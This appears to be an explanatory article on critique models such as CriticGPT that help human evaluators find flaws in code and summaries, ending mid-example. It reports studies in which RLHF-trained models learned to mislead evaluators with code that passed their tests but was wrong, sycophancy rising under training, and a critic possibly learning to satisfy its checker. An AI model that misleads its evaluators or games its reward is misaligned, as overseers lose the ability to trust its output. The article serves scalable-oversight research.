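# Critique models as aids to people who evaluate code and text

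## What a critique model does and why evaluators need one

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that reads a question and an answer to it, then writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. The comments go to the evaluator, a person who has to judge how good the answer is. OpenAI ran the founding experiments, testing critics on summaries of short texts in 2022 and on computer code in 2024. By late 2025 the company was running a critic on every code change its own developers proposed. It is still unclear how far such comments can replace expertise. Someone who could never have found a flaw alone might judge an answer as well as an expert once a critic has identified the right line, or the comments might mostly help people who were already good at the job.

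### The limit of human feedback

Critics exist because of the way companies train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at several answers from a model and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that reproduces those choices. Under the widely used Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

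$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so equal scores mean an even split, and a wider gap means a more lopsided vote. Training then pushes the chat model towards answers with high scores.

The training loop uses only people's choices, so correctness affects it only as far as people can see it. Suppose two programs do the same job, but one has a bug that no evaluator notices. People choose each program equally often, so the scores are equal and training does nothing to discourage the bug. If the buggy program also looks neater and 70% of people choose it, the formula scores it higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training favours the bug.

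Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a lead turns into behaviour. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any trait that an answer can have or lack. If a share $p$ of the model's answers has the trait beforehand, then under light training pressure $\beta$ that share changes by roughly

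$$\beta \, p(1-p)\,(\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}})$$

where the last bracket is the difference in average score between answers with the trait and answers without it. Even a slight lean among the raters therefore moves the model, as long as the model shows the trait some of the time to begin with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o because it had become too flattering to be reliable, an episode that *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) sets beside evidence that raters favour agreeable answers.

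In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes plain errors harder for people to catch. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) with RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing short programs, and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. The judges had three minutes per question or ten per program, and they could write and run their own tests on the programs. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6 to 9 points for reading answers, while correctness barely changed. False acceptance, the share of flawed answers that people judge correct, rose from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. On the questions, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and by a similar amount with another.

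The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds against 540), so they were not putting in less effort. The flawed programs had become harder to read, and they passed the few simple tests that people tend to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

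For the programming experiments, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, imitating what evaluators had done in a pilot study. Two findings suggest that this choice did not simply guarantee the result. The simulated reward correlated with real evaluators' judgments almost as strongly as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63), and models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. The evidence seems fairly strong, at least for small models and hurried evaluators.

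When a machine can check the answer, with a full set of tests or a proof checker, developers can base the reward on that check without a human evaluator. Much of what people ask of a chat model can't be checked this way. Research on scalable oversight develops methods to help people judge AI output they could not judge reliably unaided. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warned that models could learn to produce outputs with errors that people systematically miss. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) added that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as the model becomes more accurate, which makes the raters' job harder. More recently, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that AI coding systems also quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

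### From a question and an answer to a critique

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built the critique model CriticGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The model takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, which can contain several comments. Each comment accompanies a passage quoted from the answer, which shows the evaluator where to look.

Their illustration borrows a task from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, who had 47 people, most of them students, write security-sensitive code with or without an AI assistant. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's solution, cut down to its core, was this:

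```python
absolute_file_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not absolute_file_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
```

The first line expands the path to its full form and removes any "..", the notation for stepping up to a parent directory. The second tests whether the result begins with the characters "/safedir". It compares strings of characters and knows nothing of where one directory name ends, so some files get through that should not:

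| Requested path | Begins with "/safedir"? | Really inside the directory? |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | yes | yes |
| /etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir2/notes.txt | yes | no |
| /safedir/link, a symlink to /etc/passwd | yes | no |

CriticGPT commented on the line with startswith() that the check was insecure: "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." A symlink is a directory entry that points to a file somewhere else. CriticGPT recommended os.path.commonpath(), which compares paths one directory at a time, or a more robust method. The longest path that "/safedir2/notes.txt" and "/safedir" share is "/", so a check that requires "/safedir" would reject the request.

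An evaluator who added only the recommended function, commonpath(), would have closed just one of the two holes, because abspath() does not resolve symlinks. Python's *os.path* documentation lists a different function, realpath(), that follows them to the real file.

The critic needs the question as well as the answer. GPT-4's function correctly opens files in "/safedir", and it is wrong only because it can also open files elsewhere, which the question forbids.

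The error is also common. Perry and colleagues found that the assistant in their study, which ran on OpenAI's Codex, often produced the same prefix check. Only 4 of the 33 participants with the assistant wrote a secure answer to this task, compared with 4 of the 14 without it. These numbers are small, and the assistant's effect on this task was not statistically significant after controlling for programming experience and security courses. The trust ratings are perhaps more informative. Among participants with the assistant, those who wrote insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average for this task, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure answers.

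Codex is long out of date, but the same mistake still occurs in software. NIST's *CVE-2026-40256 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, records it in Weblate, a translation tool. Weblate's path check could accept a directory named "repo_outside" as part of "repo" until version 5.17 fixed it. A conventional scanner can also catch this kind of mistake. CodeQL's *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote* documents a ready-made rule for the Java version. Such a rule covers only the pattern it was written for, whereas a critic can comment on anything in the answer.

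### Checking a flaw and finding one

The method assumes that judging the model's help is easier than judging the original answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the study of summaries, and give the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the more familiar example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

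A critique can save an evaluator a lot of checking, as in 3-SAT, one of the test problems that Saunders and colleagues used. The solver gets a long list of short logical clauses and must choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. A critique of a wrong solution names one clause that fails, say "not g, or f, or a". However long the list is, the evaluator can confirm that the solution is wrong by checking that g is true and that f and a are false. Without the critique, the evaluator would have to check clauses until one failed.

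The "/safedir" comment works much the same way. An evaluator who doubts it can create a directory "/safedir2", put a file in it and run the function. That takes a minute or two and no knowledge of security. The hard part is thinking of the sibling directory, and the critic's comment already supplies that idea.

The assumption looks much weaker for another of CriticGPT's critiques, on an encryption function written by a participant in the study by Perry and colleagues. One comment was that the code discarded the authentication tag, which lets a recipient detect tampering. Another was that the code imported its encryption library, pycryptodome, as "Crypto" when the preferred name is "Cryptodome", and that "Crypto" could clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in this critique is a hallucinated bug, meaning a problem that does not exist,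 but they do not say which.

The comment about the name is the more doubtful one, since Perry and colleagues themselves marked answers down for leaving out authentication. But an evaluator who has only the critique would find both comments equally knowledgeable. Running the code settles neither, because the function encrypts and decrypts without error. To check the claim about the name, the evaluator has to know, or look up, how two libraries with nearly the same name are installed, and someone who already knew that would have had less need of the critic. One reason the 2024 team gives for training the critic on bugs that people had inserted on purpose is that contractors may struggle to validate obscure claims.

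A critique can give the evaluator evidence that an answer is flawed, but a critic that reports no flaws provides no comparable evidence that the answer is sound. The evaluator then either trusts that there are no flaws or searches for them unaided.

### What a critic is not

A reward model also judges answers, but it returns only a score, so the evaluator has no reasons to check. In self-correction, the critique goes back to a model, and no person has to read it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), for example, keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the model's revised answer is correct. In debate, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, competing AI agents argue for and against a claim before a human judge. A critique model argues only one side, and no second model defends the answer.

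### Precision, recall and the people who read critiques

Recall and precision measure how good a critique is. Suppose a program has four real flaws, and a critic makes five comments, of which three name real flaws and two describe problems that do not exist. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. A critic that made twelve comments and caught all four flaws would have 100% recall but only 33% precision, and the evaluator would have to rule out eight false alarms.

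In a talk with the same title as the 2025 article, Trębacz described the balance between precision and recall as the most basic setting on a code reviewer. Asking GPT-5 to list every issue it can find in a code change gives high recall but poor precision. Asking only for serious bugs that the developer would surely fix raises precision and lowers recall.

Precision in this sense does not account for nitpicks, which are true comments too minor to be worth the reader's time. Besides the useful comment, CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" code included others, such as a complaint that the function opens files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated how serious these other issues were.

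How much harm a false alarm or a nitpick does depends on who has to deal with it. In the 2022 experiments, the evaluators were paid labelers from the same pool of people whose critiques had trained the model. The 2024 evaluators were programming contractors who also rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, though McAleese and colleagues could tell from their reviews that some lacked knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular library. Professional developers read the critiques from OpenAI's current reviewer, which Trębacz (2025) reports covers all of the company's internal pull requests (code changes submitted for review). None of these groups consists of beginners, but the contractors were not the most skilled people available either. McAleese and colleagues write that one could surely find people who outperform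 the models they tested.

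## Whether critiques help people find more flaws in summaries

The 2022 labelers worked on topic-based summaries, which each cover one aspect of a text, usually in two to ten sentences. Saunders and colleagues collected more than 6,000 of them, on short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. One task was to summarize the setting of a story about a quiet king. A model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can easily confirm this because the narrator eventually calls the king "Minecraft Steve".

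### Training by imitation

Labelers supplied the material that the critic learned from. They first wrote questions and summaries, and a model learned to summarize from these. They then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, keeping each critique to one specific problem and grading it from minor to critical. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 15,000 of these critiques, which means that they continued its training so that it would write what a labeler would write. Finally, labelers read critiques by the model and marked whether each was valid and helpful. From about 42,000 such judgments, the model learned to give any critique a helpfulness score

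$$h = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

where $P(\text{Yes})$ and $P(\text{No})$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question whether the critique is helpful. A high score means only that the model expects a labeler to approve.

A single model learned all these tasks together, so it had the same knowledge available when critiquing its own summaries as when writing them.

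### The experiment

Each question in the experiment had three summaries. The best model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Six other labelers, none of whom had seen the text before, each criticized one summary, so that every summary was criticized once with the model's help and once without. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than most of those in training, because Saunders and colleagues wanted a task on which help would make more difference.

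Assisted labelers saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, ranked by helpfulness score, with the scores shown. The model had to write critiques even when the summary had no flaws, so labelers had to ignore the bad ones. They could click on a critique to copy it into their own list, then edit it. Both groups had as much time as they wanted and were told to list every critique they could think of, but to read only as much of the text as they needed.

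With help, labelers listed about 50% more critiques, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. They found something to criticize in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Much of this came directly from the model. Assisted labelers adopted roughly as many model critiques as unassisted labelers found by themselves, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. If the total rose by half, assisted labelers must have written only about half as many critiques themselves as the unassisted group did. So some of the model's critiques probably replaced ones the labelers would have written anyway. The largest increases were in minor critiques and in critiques about omissions. Labelers also reported more major and critical flaws, and somewhat more inaccuracies.

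An earlier trial in the same project varied the number of critiques on display:

| Model critiques shown | Critiques found per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

Four critiques may have made labelers about half a minute faster, but that difference is close to the margin of error. Eight critiques saved no time. With help, labelers found 77% more flaws in about six minutes. Help also made little difference to the time in the main experiment, apart from about a minute for each additional critique.

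Saunders and colleagues also tried to save labelers time by having the model highlight supporting quotations in the text. This saved a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. A simpler method, highlighting the longest strings of characters shared by the critique and the text, saved almost as much time.

### Why the experiment needed planted flaws

These figures count the critiques that labelers accepted, and labelers can be wrong. If a critique convinces a labeler that a sound summary is flawed, the count goes up and the rating goes down, just as they would for a real flaw. We can't distinguish the two cases with ordinary summaries, because nobody has an independent list of their flaws.

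The misleading summaries avoided this problem. The labelers who wrote them had deliberately put in a flaw, and they wrote down the critique that a careful reader ought to make. They later checked whether other labelers had found the flaw, and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| Misleading summaries | Unassisted | Assisted |
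|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid critiques per summary (approximate) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is the study's best evidence that the critiques helped. It is about two and a half times its standard error if we treat the groups as independent, so it is unlikely to be luck. Precision hardly changed, so the help did not make labelers noticeably more gullible. But a longer list with the same precision contains more false critiques as well as more true ones. Even with eight critiques, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

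One of the published examples concerns Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. The misleading summary made the ministry responsible for preventing offences by judges, but the text gives it no authority over them. The unassisted labeler pointed out two omissions but missed this error. The assisted labeler adopted a critique identifying the error and marked it as major. Even so, both labelers rated the summary 5 out of 7.

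Another example, on the Isle of Man Treasury, went worse. The author had removed a sentence saying that there were almost 50 responsibilities, and neither labeler noticed. The assisted labeler instead adopted a critique that the Treasury "is not the Customs and Excise Division", which had a helpfulness score of just 0.04. That labeler rated the summary a point lower than the unassisted labeler did. Without a planted flaw to check against, the lower rating would have looked like evidence that the critique had helped.

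The check has weaknesses of its own. The labelers who wrote the misleading summaries rejected 27% of the critiques that people had written without help, so either labelers often make mistakes or these ones were strict. People may also plant different flaws from the ones that models produce by accident. More importantly, every summary in this check had a real flaw, so the check can't show whether critiques lead people to reject sound summaries.

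The same ambiguity has come up with much newer models. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two collections of summaries that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful to the source. Two of the researchers reviewed 141 cases in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. The reviewers could see each model's reasons and the words it flagged.

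In 44 of these cases, both models reported an error where the original label had none, and the final decision agreed with the models in 43. In another 40, both models reported no error where the label had one, and the final decision agreed with the models in only 27. When the two reviewers could not agree, the decision was made by a vote that included the models. The models may well have been right about nearly all of the 44, but the reviewers had read the models' arguments and none for the original labels. Because no errors had been planted, it is hard to tell whether the models' arguments were correct or just persuasive.

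*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict together with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. This gives some reason to worry about persuasion, because the 2022 labelers saw a somewhat similar display, with a helpfulness score beside every critique.

### An easy task, and a critic that learned from the people it helped

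Summarization is an undemanding test of whether critiques help evaluators. OpenAI acknowledged this when it announced the results, noting that people understand the task well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. This leaves fairly little for a critic to add, and Saunders and colleagues warn that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to a harder one.

People still miss errors on easy tasks. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models check summaries sentence by sentence, then looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but that contained a sentence all five models flagged. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the collection. A human reviewer compared a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged with the source texts and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is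 small, but the result fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that people go by their overall impression and pass a summary if most of it is right. If so, a critique that identifies a single bad sentence would help people notice errors they would otherwise overlook.

The lack of firm ground truth seems a more serious problem. Apart from the planted flaws, the only standard in the 2022 study was the labelers' opinion, and labelers often disagreed. They agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful roughly 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two summaries was better, so by this measure critiques were no easier to judge than summaries.

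The critic had learned from the same pool of labelers it assisted, so Saunders and colleagues describe it as a way to make those labelers more careful. It could point out flaws that a colleague would have noticed, and labelers could usually confirm them by checking the text. This is useful, but it does not supply expertise that the reader lacks. The experiment did not compare experts with non-experts, so it does not show whether critiques would narrow the gap between them.

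### Whether the critic keeps up with the writer

As models make subtler mistakes, the mistakes become harder for both critique models and human evaluators to find. If models improved faster at writing than at critiquing, their critiques would become less useful as people needed them more.

Saunders and colleagues had five models of different capability criticize their own summaries. The better models' summaries were harder to fault. Labelers found nothing to criticize in more than 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Labelers still judged the larger models' critiques of their own summaries helpful more often, and this held for the subset of summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw. Across these five models, then, the ability to critique improved faster than the summaries became harder to critique.

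The models could also use critiques to rewrite their summaries, though the results were noisy. Labelers tended to prefer the large models' rewrites to the originals, while small models' rewrites were little or no better. Using a critique seemed to work better than a plain request to improve the summary only if the model generated several critiques and chose the one with the highest helpfulness score.

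Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the scaling trend was fundamental. Their training data contained more critiques of larger models' summaries, though they thought this mattered little. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and 3-SAT, and they did not know whether it would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models also did not state every flaw they could detect.

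Later work supports part of the trend. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applied one training method to three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, and the larger models were much better critics. The F1 score for identifying errors was 12.5% with 1.5 billion parameters, 29.9% with 7 billion and 45.1% with 72 billion. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

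Results are less encouraging when the writer improves and the critic stays the same. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers too. But Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while a strong model's early mistake often led to a consistent but wrong solution. These judges gave verdicts and did not write critiques for people, and all of the models are now well behind the best. Still, it seems risky to assume that an older critic will work well on a newer model's answers.

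Models also don't always benefit from criticizing themselves. In *RealCritic* (2025), models' average results changed by between −5.1% and +3.3% when they criticized and corrected their own solutions. o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, gained the most. On two sets of specialist questions, even o1-mini did worse after self-critique, and losses across the models ranged from 10% to 35.6%.

### Model critiques and human critiques

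Saunders and colleagues compared critiques of summaries in which people had found flaws. Labelers judged the human critiques helpful substantially more often than those written by the best critique model of 2022. That model did better than InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model of the time, which wrote surprisingly helpful critiques despite having no training for this task. A critic evidently doesn't have to be better than its reader to be useful. Someone who reads eight mediocre critiques may still find one point they had missed.

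AI critiques have since compared better with human ones, at least for research papers, a more demanding kind of text. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, in which 22,977 papers each received an AI review alongside the human ones. The system examined each paper in several stages, could run code and search the web, and checked its draft for unsupported claims. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and program committee members rated the AI reviews above the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors.

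The respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system and chose whether to answer, so their ratings are weaker evidence than a test with planted flaws would be. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers, and their system caught substantially more of them than a simple AI-written review did. The comparison with human reviewers comes from the survey, in which 46.6% of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

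## Flaws a model can detect but does not explain

A critique model can help an evaluator only through what it writes. Suppose a model gives a summary a 90% chance of containing a flaw, then writes eight comments about style. The comments leave out whatever led the model to its estimate, so the evaluator finds nothing serious in them and approves the summary.

Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how many flaws a model detects but does not explain. The same model wrote, judged and critiqued the summaries, so a difference in knowledge between judge and critic couldn't by itself account for the unexplained flaws.

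### Three abilities on one scale

The comparison covers generating an answer, discriminating (saying yes or no when asked whether an answer has flaws) and critiquing. The model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" give each answer a flaw score, calculated the same way as the helpfulness score for critiques.

An answer, a score and a comment have no common unit. Saunders and colleagues therefore used each ability to choose among answers from the same generator, and measured how good the chosen answers were:

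- For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For discrimination, the model wrote N answers and they kept the one with the lowest flaw score.
- For critique, the model wrote N answers and a critique of each. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and they kept the answer that came out best.

The discriminator-critique gap is the amount by which a model's discrimination performance exceeds its critique performance. A positive gap suggests that the model detects flaws it doesn't explain.

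Suppose N = 2 and there are 100 questions, each with one sound answer and one flawed answer from the model. Picking at random gives 50 sound answers. If the flawed answer gets the higher flaw score in 80 of the pairs, the discriminator picks 80 sound answers. Suppose also that the model's critique identifies the real flaw in 40 pairs, and that the person rightly rejects all its other critiques. The person then picks the sound answer in those 40 pairs. In the other 60, the person has no valid critique to use, and choosing at random yields 30 more sound answers, for a total of 70.

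| Method of choosing | Sound answers out of 100 | Win rate against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick (generation) | 50 | 50% |
| Checked critiques | 70 | 60% |
| Flaw score (discrimination) | 80 | 65% |
| Perfect choice | 100 | 75% |

The gap here is 10 sound answers, or 5 points of win rate. Win rate, one of the study's measures, counts a tie as half a win. Even a perfect choice has a win rate of only 75%, because half of the ordinary answers are also sound and tie with it. The highest possible win rate when choosing from N answers is $1 - \frac{1}{2N}$.

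Choosing between answers to the same question has a further advantage. A discriminator can't score well merely by recognizing which questions are hard.

### Where the gap appeared

With N = 2, Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and the logic puzzle 3-SAT, but a negative gap for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts. For summaries, larger models were better at both critique and discrimination, but the gap stayed about the same across the five models. On most of the artificial tasks the gap may have shrunk as models grew, but on RACE it moved the other way.

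A negative gap implies that a model can explain more flaws than it can detect. It can arise because a person checks the critiques (for the artificial tasks, a program with the right answers stood in for the person). The model can offer a critique that it has little confidence in, and the check discards it if it is wrong. This amounts to a small search for a correct critique, which the discriminator doesn't get.

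RACE shows how much this can matter. In one published example, the model answers two questions with four options each, and a valid critique must name the wrong answer and give the right one. If one of the two answers is wrong, a critic that guesses blindly will be right one time in six. The check throws out all its other guesses, including any about a sound set of answers. With one sound and one flawed set to choose from, blind guessing would pick the sound set with probability

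$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 58\%$$

while a discriminator that knew nothing would stay at 50%. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model's own helpfulness score replaced the check, but they did not test this.

Critiques of summaries had the same advantage, but discrimination still did better, which makes that positive gap more convincing. Letting a person check eight critiques of each summary worked better than letting them check one, but still seemed to fall short of the flaw score.

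The gap for summaries could still overstate what the model failed to explain. Saunders and colleagues note that a discriminator might recognize a labeler's writing style and predict flaws because that person's summaries often have them. It could then be right about a summary without detecting a flaw in it.

### A discriminator can miss what a critic finds

McAleese and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with computer code, where they knew which programs contained an inserted bug. They trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with a program, adding a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data to make them as accurate as possible. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose steadily with model size.

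McAleese and colleagues looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of them. If the discriminator had captured all of the underlying model's knowledge about the code, critics should have done badly on these programs. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract a model's knowledge, and they left the gap to future work.

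The 54% is hard to interpret because the two models were tested differently. A critique counts as catching the bug if any of its comments describes it, even if all the others are false alarms, while the discriminator must give a single verdict. So the critics might not have been able to tell these programs from sound ones. Still, the result shows that the discriminator is a poor measure of a model's knowledge. It can miss flaws the model can describe, and it can be right for reasons unrelated to a flaw, such as writing style. The gap between discrimination and critique could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between a model's knowledge and its explanations.

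### Verdicts and reasons in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 measurement in 2025 or 2026 on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The closest evidence comes from comparing a model's verdicts with the reasons it gives for them.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had leading models judge 888 AI-written proofs in advanced mathematics. Experts had already marked the errors in each proof. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. Across all models and settings tested, the average gap between these two rates was 12.3 percentage points.

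Some of these drops may come from flaws that a model detected but explained badly. Others are probably luck. GPT-5.5 also rejected about 21% of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as an error. The same strictness will sometimes lead it to reject an invalid proof for a trivial reason. The 2022 method would help distinguish these explanations because it tests discrimination separately from critique.

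Luck matters even more when a model only has to say which of two answers is better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with those of human judges. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When models solved mathematical problems themselves, they very rarely reached right answers through invalid reasoning, presumably because the solutions are hard to guess.

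Training seems to account for part of the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that a model rewarded only for scoring a flawed proof correctly can invent problems and still earn full marks. They trained a second model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, then made its rating part of the reward. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores were no more accurate than before. Since the checker supplied both the reward and the final rating, some of the rise may only mean that the critic learned to satisfy the checker. Still, better explanations at the same level of detection would narrow the gap.

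Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that training on verdicts alone can make explanations worse. Before training, their model gave about 25% of the reasons that human judges had written for preferring one answer to another. Training on verdicts alone lowered this to 21%, while rewarding reasons as well raised it to 37%. The best of the 19 leading models they tested reached only about 40%. These figures measure agreement with people, but a model may have a sound reason that no judge thought of.

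Rewarding a model for its reasons may also improve detection. In experiments by Kong and colleagues, a model trained on verdicts alone rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and one trained on both verdicts and reasons rejected 72.1%. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference could easily be noise.

Other researchers look for knowledge inside the model with probes, small classifiers that read its internal activity. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in arithmetic problems. Given a random pair of one corrupted and one clean problem, their probe scored the corrupted one higher more than 98% of the time. The models' stated confidence clustered at two extreme values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both. The models seem to have had information that they didn't express. But they were small (3 to 8 billion parameters),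 only one ran in a reasoning mode, and Goel and colleagues asked them for a confidence rating, not a critique. The models might have identified the error if asked directly to find it.

### Whether closing the gap would expose a model's errors

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model with no gap between detecting and explaining flaws could tell people why each of its poor answers is poor, so people would notice the misleading ones. They call this discussion highly speculative, but think such a model could be a substantial step towards solving the technical side of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

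Developers could train on an accurate discriminator's score and do without the explanation, but the discriminator learns from people's labels, so it shares their blind spots, as a reward model does. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. No label marks it, so a discriminator cannot learn about it from the labels. A critic might still describe it, and people could then confirm it.

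This seems a good reason to want explanations, but closing the gap does not guarantee useful critiques, since a model that detects no flaws has no gap either. In the example with 100 pairs, discrimination and critique would each pick 50 sound answers, and the evaluator would learn nothing. The argument also holds only if evaluators can tell valid critiques from invalid ones, and the 2022 labelers often disagreed about critiques.

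A more basic objection is that some good judgments rest on patterns nobody can put into words. People easily tell cats from dogs, but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog. A model may likewise judge an answer from many weak statistical cues, none of which would convince a reader. Saunders and colleagues accept that the gap might therefore stay large even after much effort. Pressing such a model for a comment could produce an invented one.

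Some evidence suggests that a model can register an error without any usable indication of where it is. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two small reasoning models on hard mathematics. Their probes predicted fairly well whether a final answer was wrong. They then tried to locate the error in attempts where one step had ruined any realistic chance of success, but no single probe did better than a rule that used only the attempt's length to pick a late step. The location might be encoded in a form that these probes couldn't read. But if it isn't encoded at all, better critique training can't elicit it.

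The code experiments can't show how common such cases are. Whoever inserted a bug also wrote an explanation of it, so every inserted bug was explainable. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain, but they did not study such bugs.

The objection seems right that the gap can't be closed completely, but it seems weaker as an argument against narrowing it, since rewarding good reasons already appears to improve critiques. For the flaws that remain unexplained, developers could show evaluators the flaw score alone as a warning to look harder. They would know that something was probably wrong but would still have to find it, which is easier for an expert than for a beginner.

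## How a critic was trained to find bugs in code

The 2022 critic learned mainly by imitating critiques that labelers had written. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues used RLHF as for chat answers, but applied it to critiques. Contractors compared several critiques of the same program, and training pushed the model towards the kind they ranked highest. This method has the same weakness that critics are supposed to remedy, because a contractor who can't tell whether a comment is true may reward it for sounding expert. The team's main defence was to have contractors insert bugs into programs themselves and then judge critiques of those programs.

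### Planting a bug

The programs came from ChatGPT's training pipeline. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half of the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. Contractors then edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, a step the team calls tampering.

In the published illustration, a user asks for a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer is correct, and the contractor changes one line:

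```python
# ChatGPT's version
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# after the contractor's edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The original creates a new empty list on every pass through the loop. The edited version creates one empty list and repeats a reference to it n times. For n = 3, both versions print as three empty lists, and Python counts the two results as equal, so a quick test would pass. The bug appears only when someone uses the lists:

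```python
rows = n_lists(3)
rows[0].append("x")
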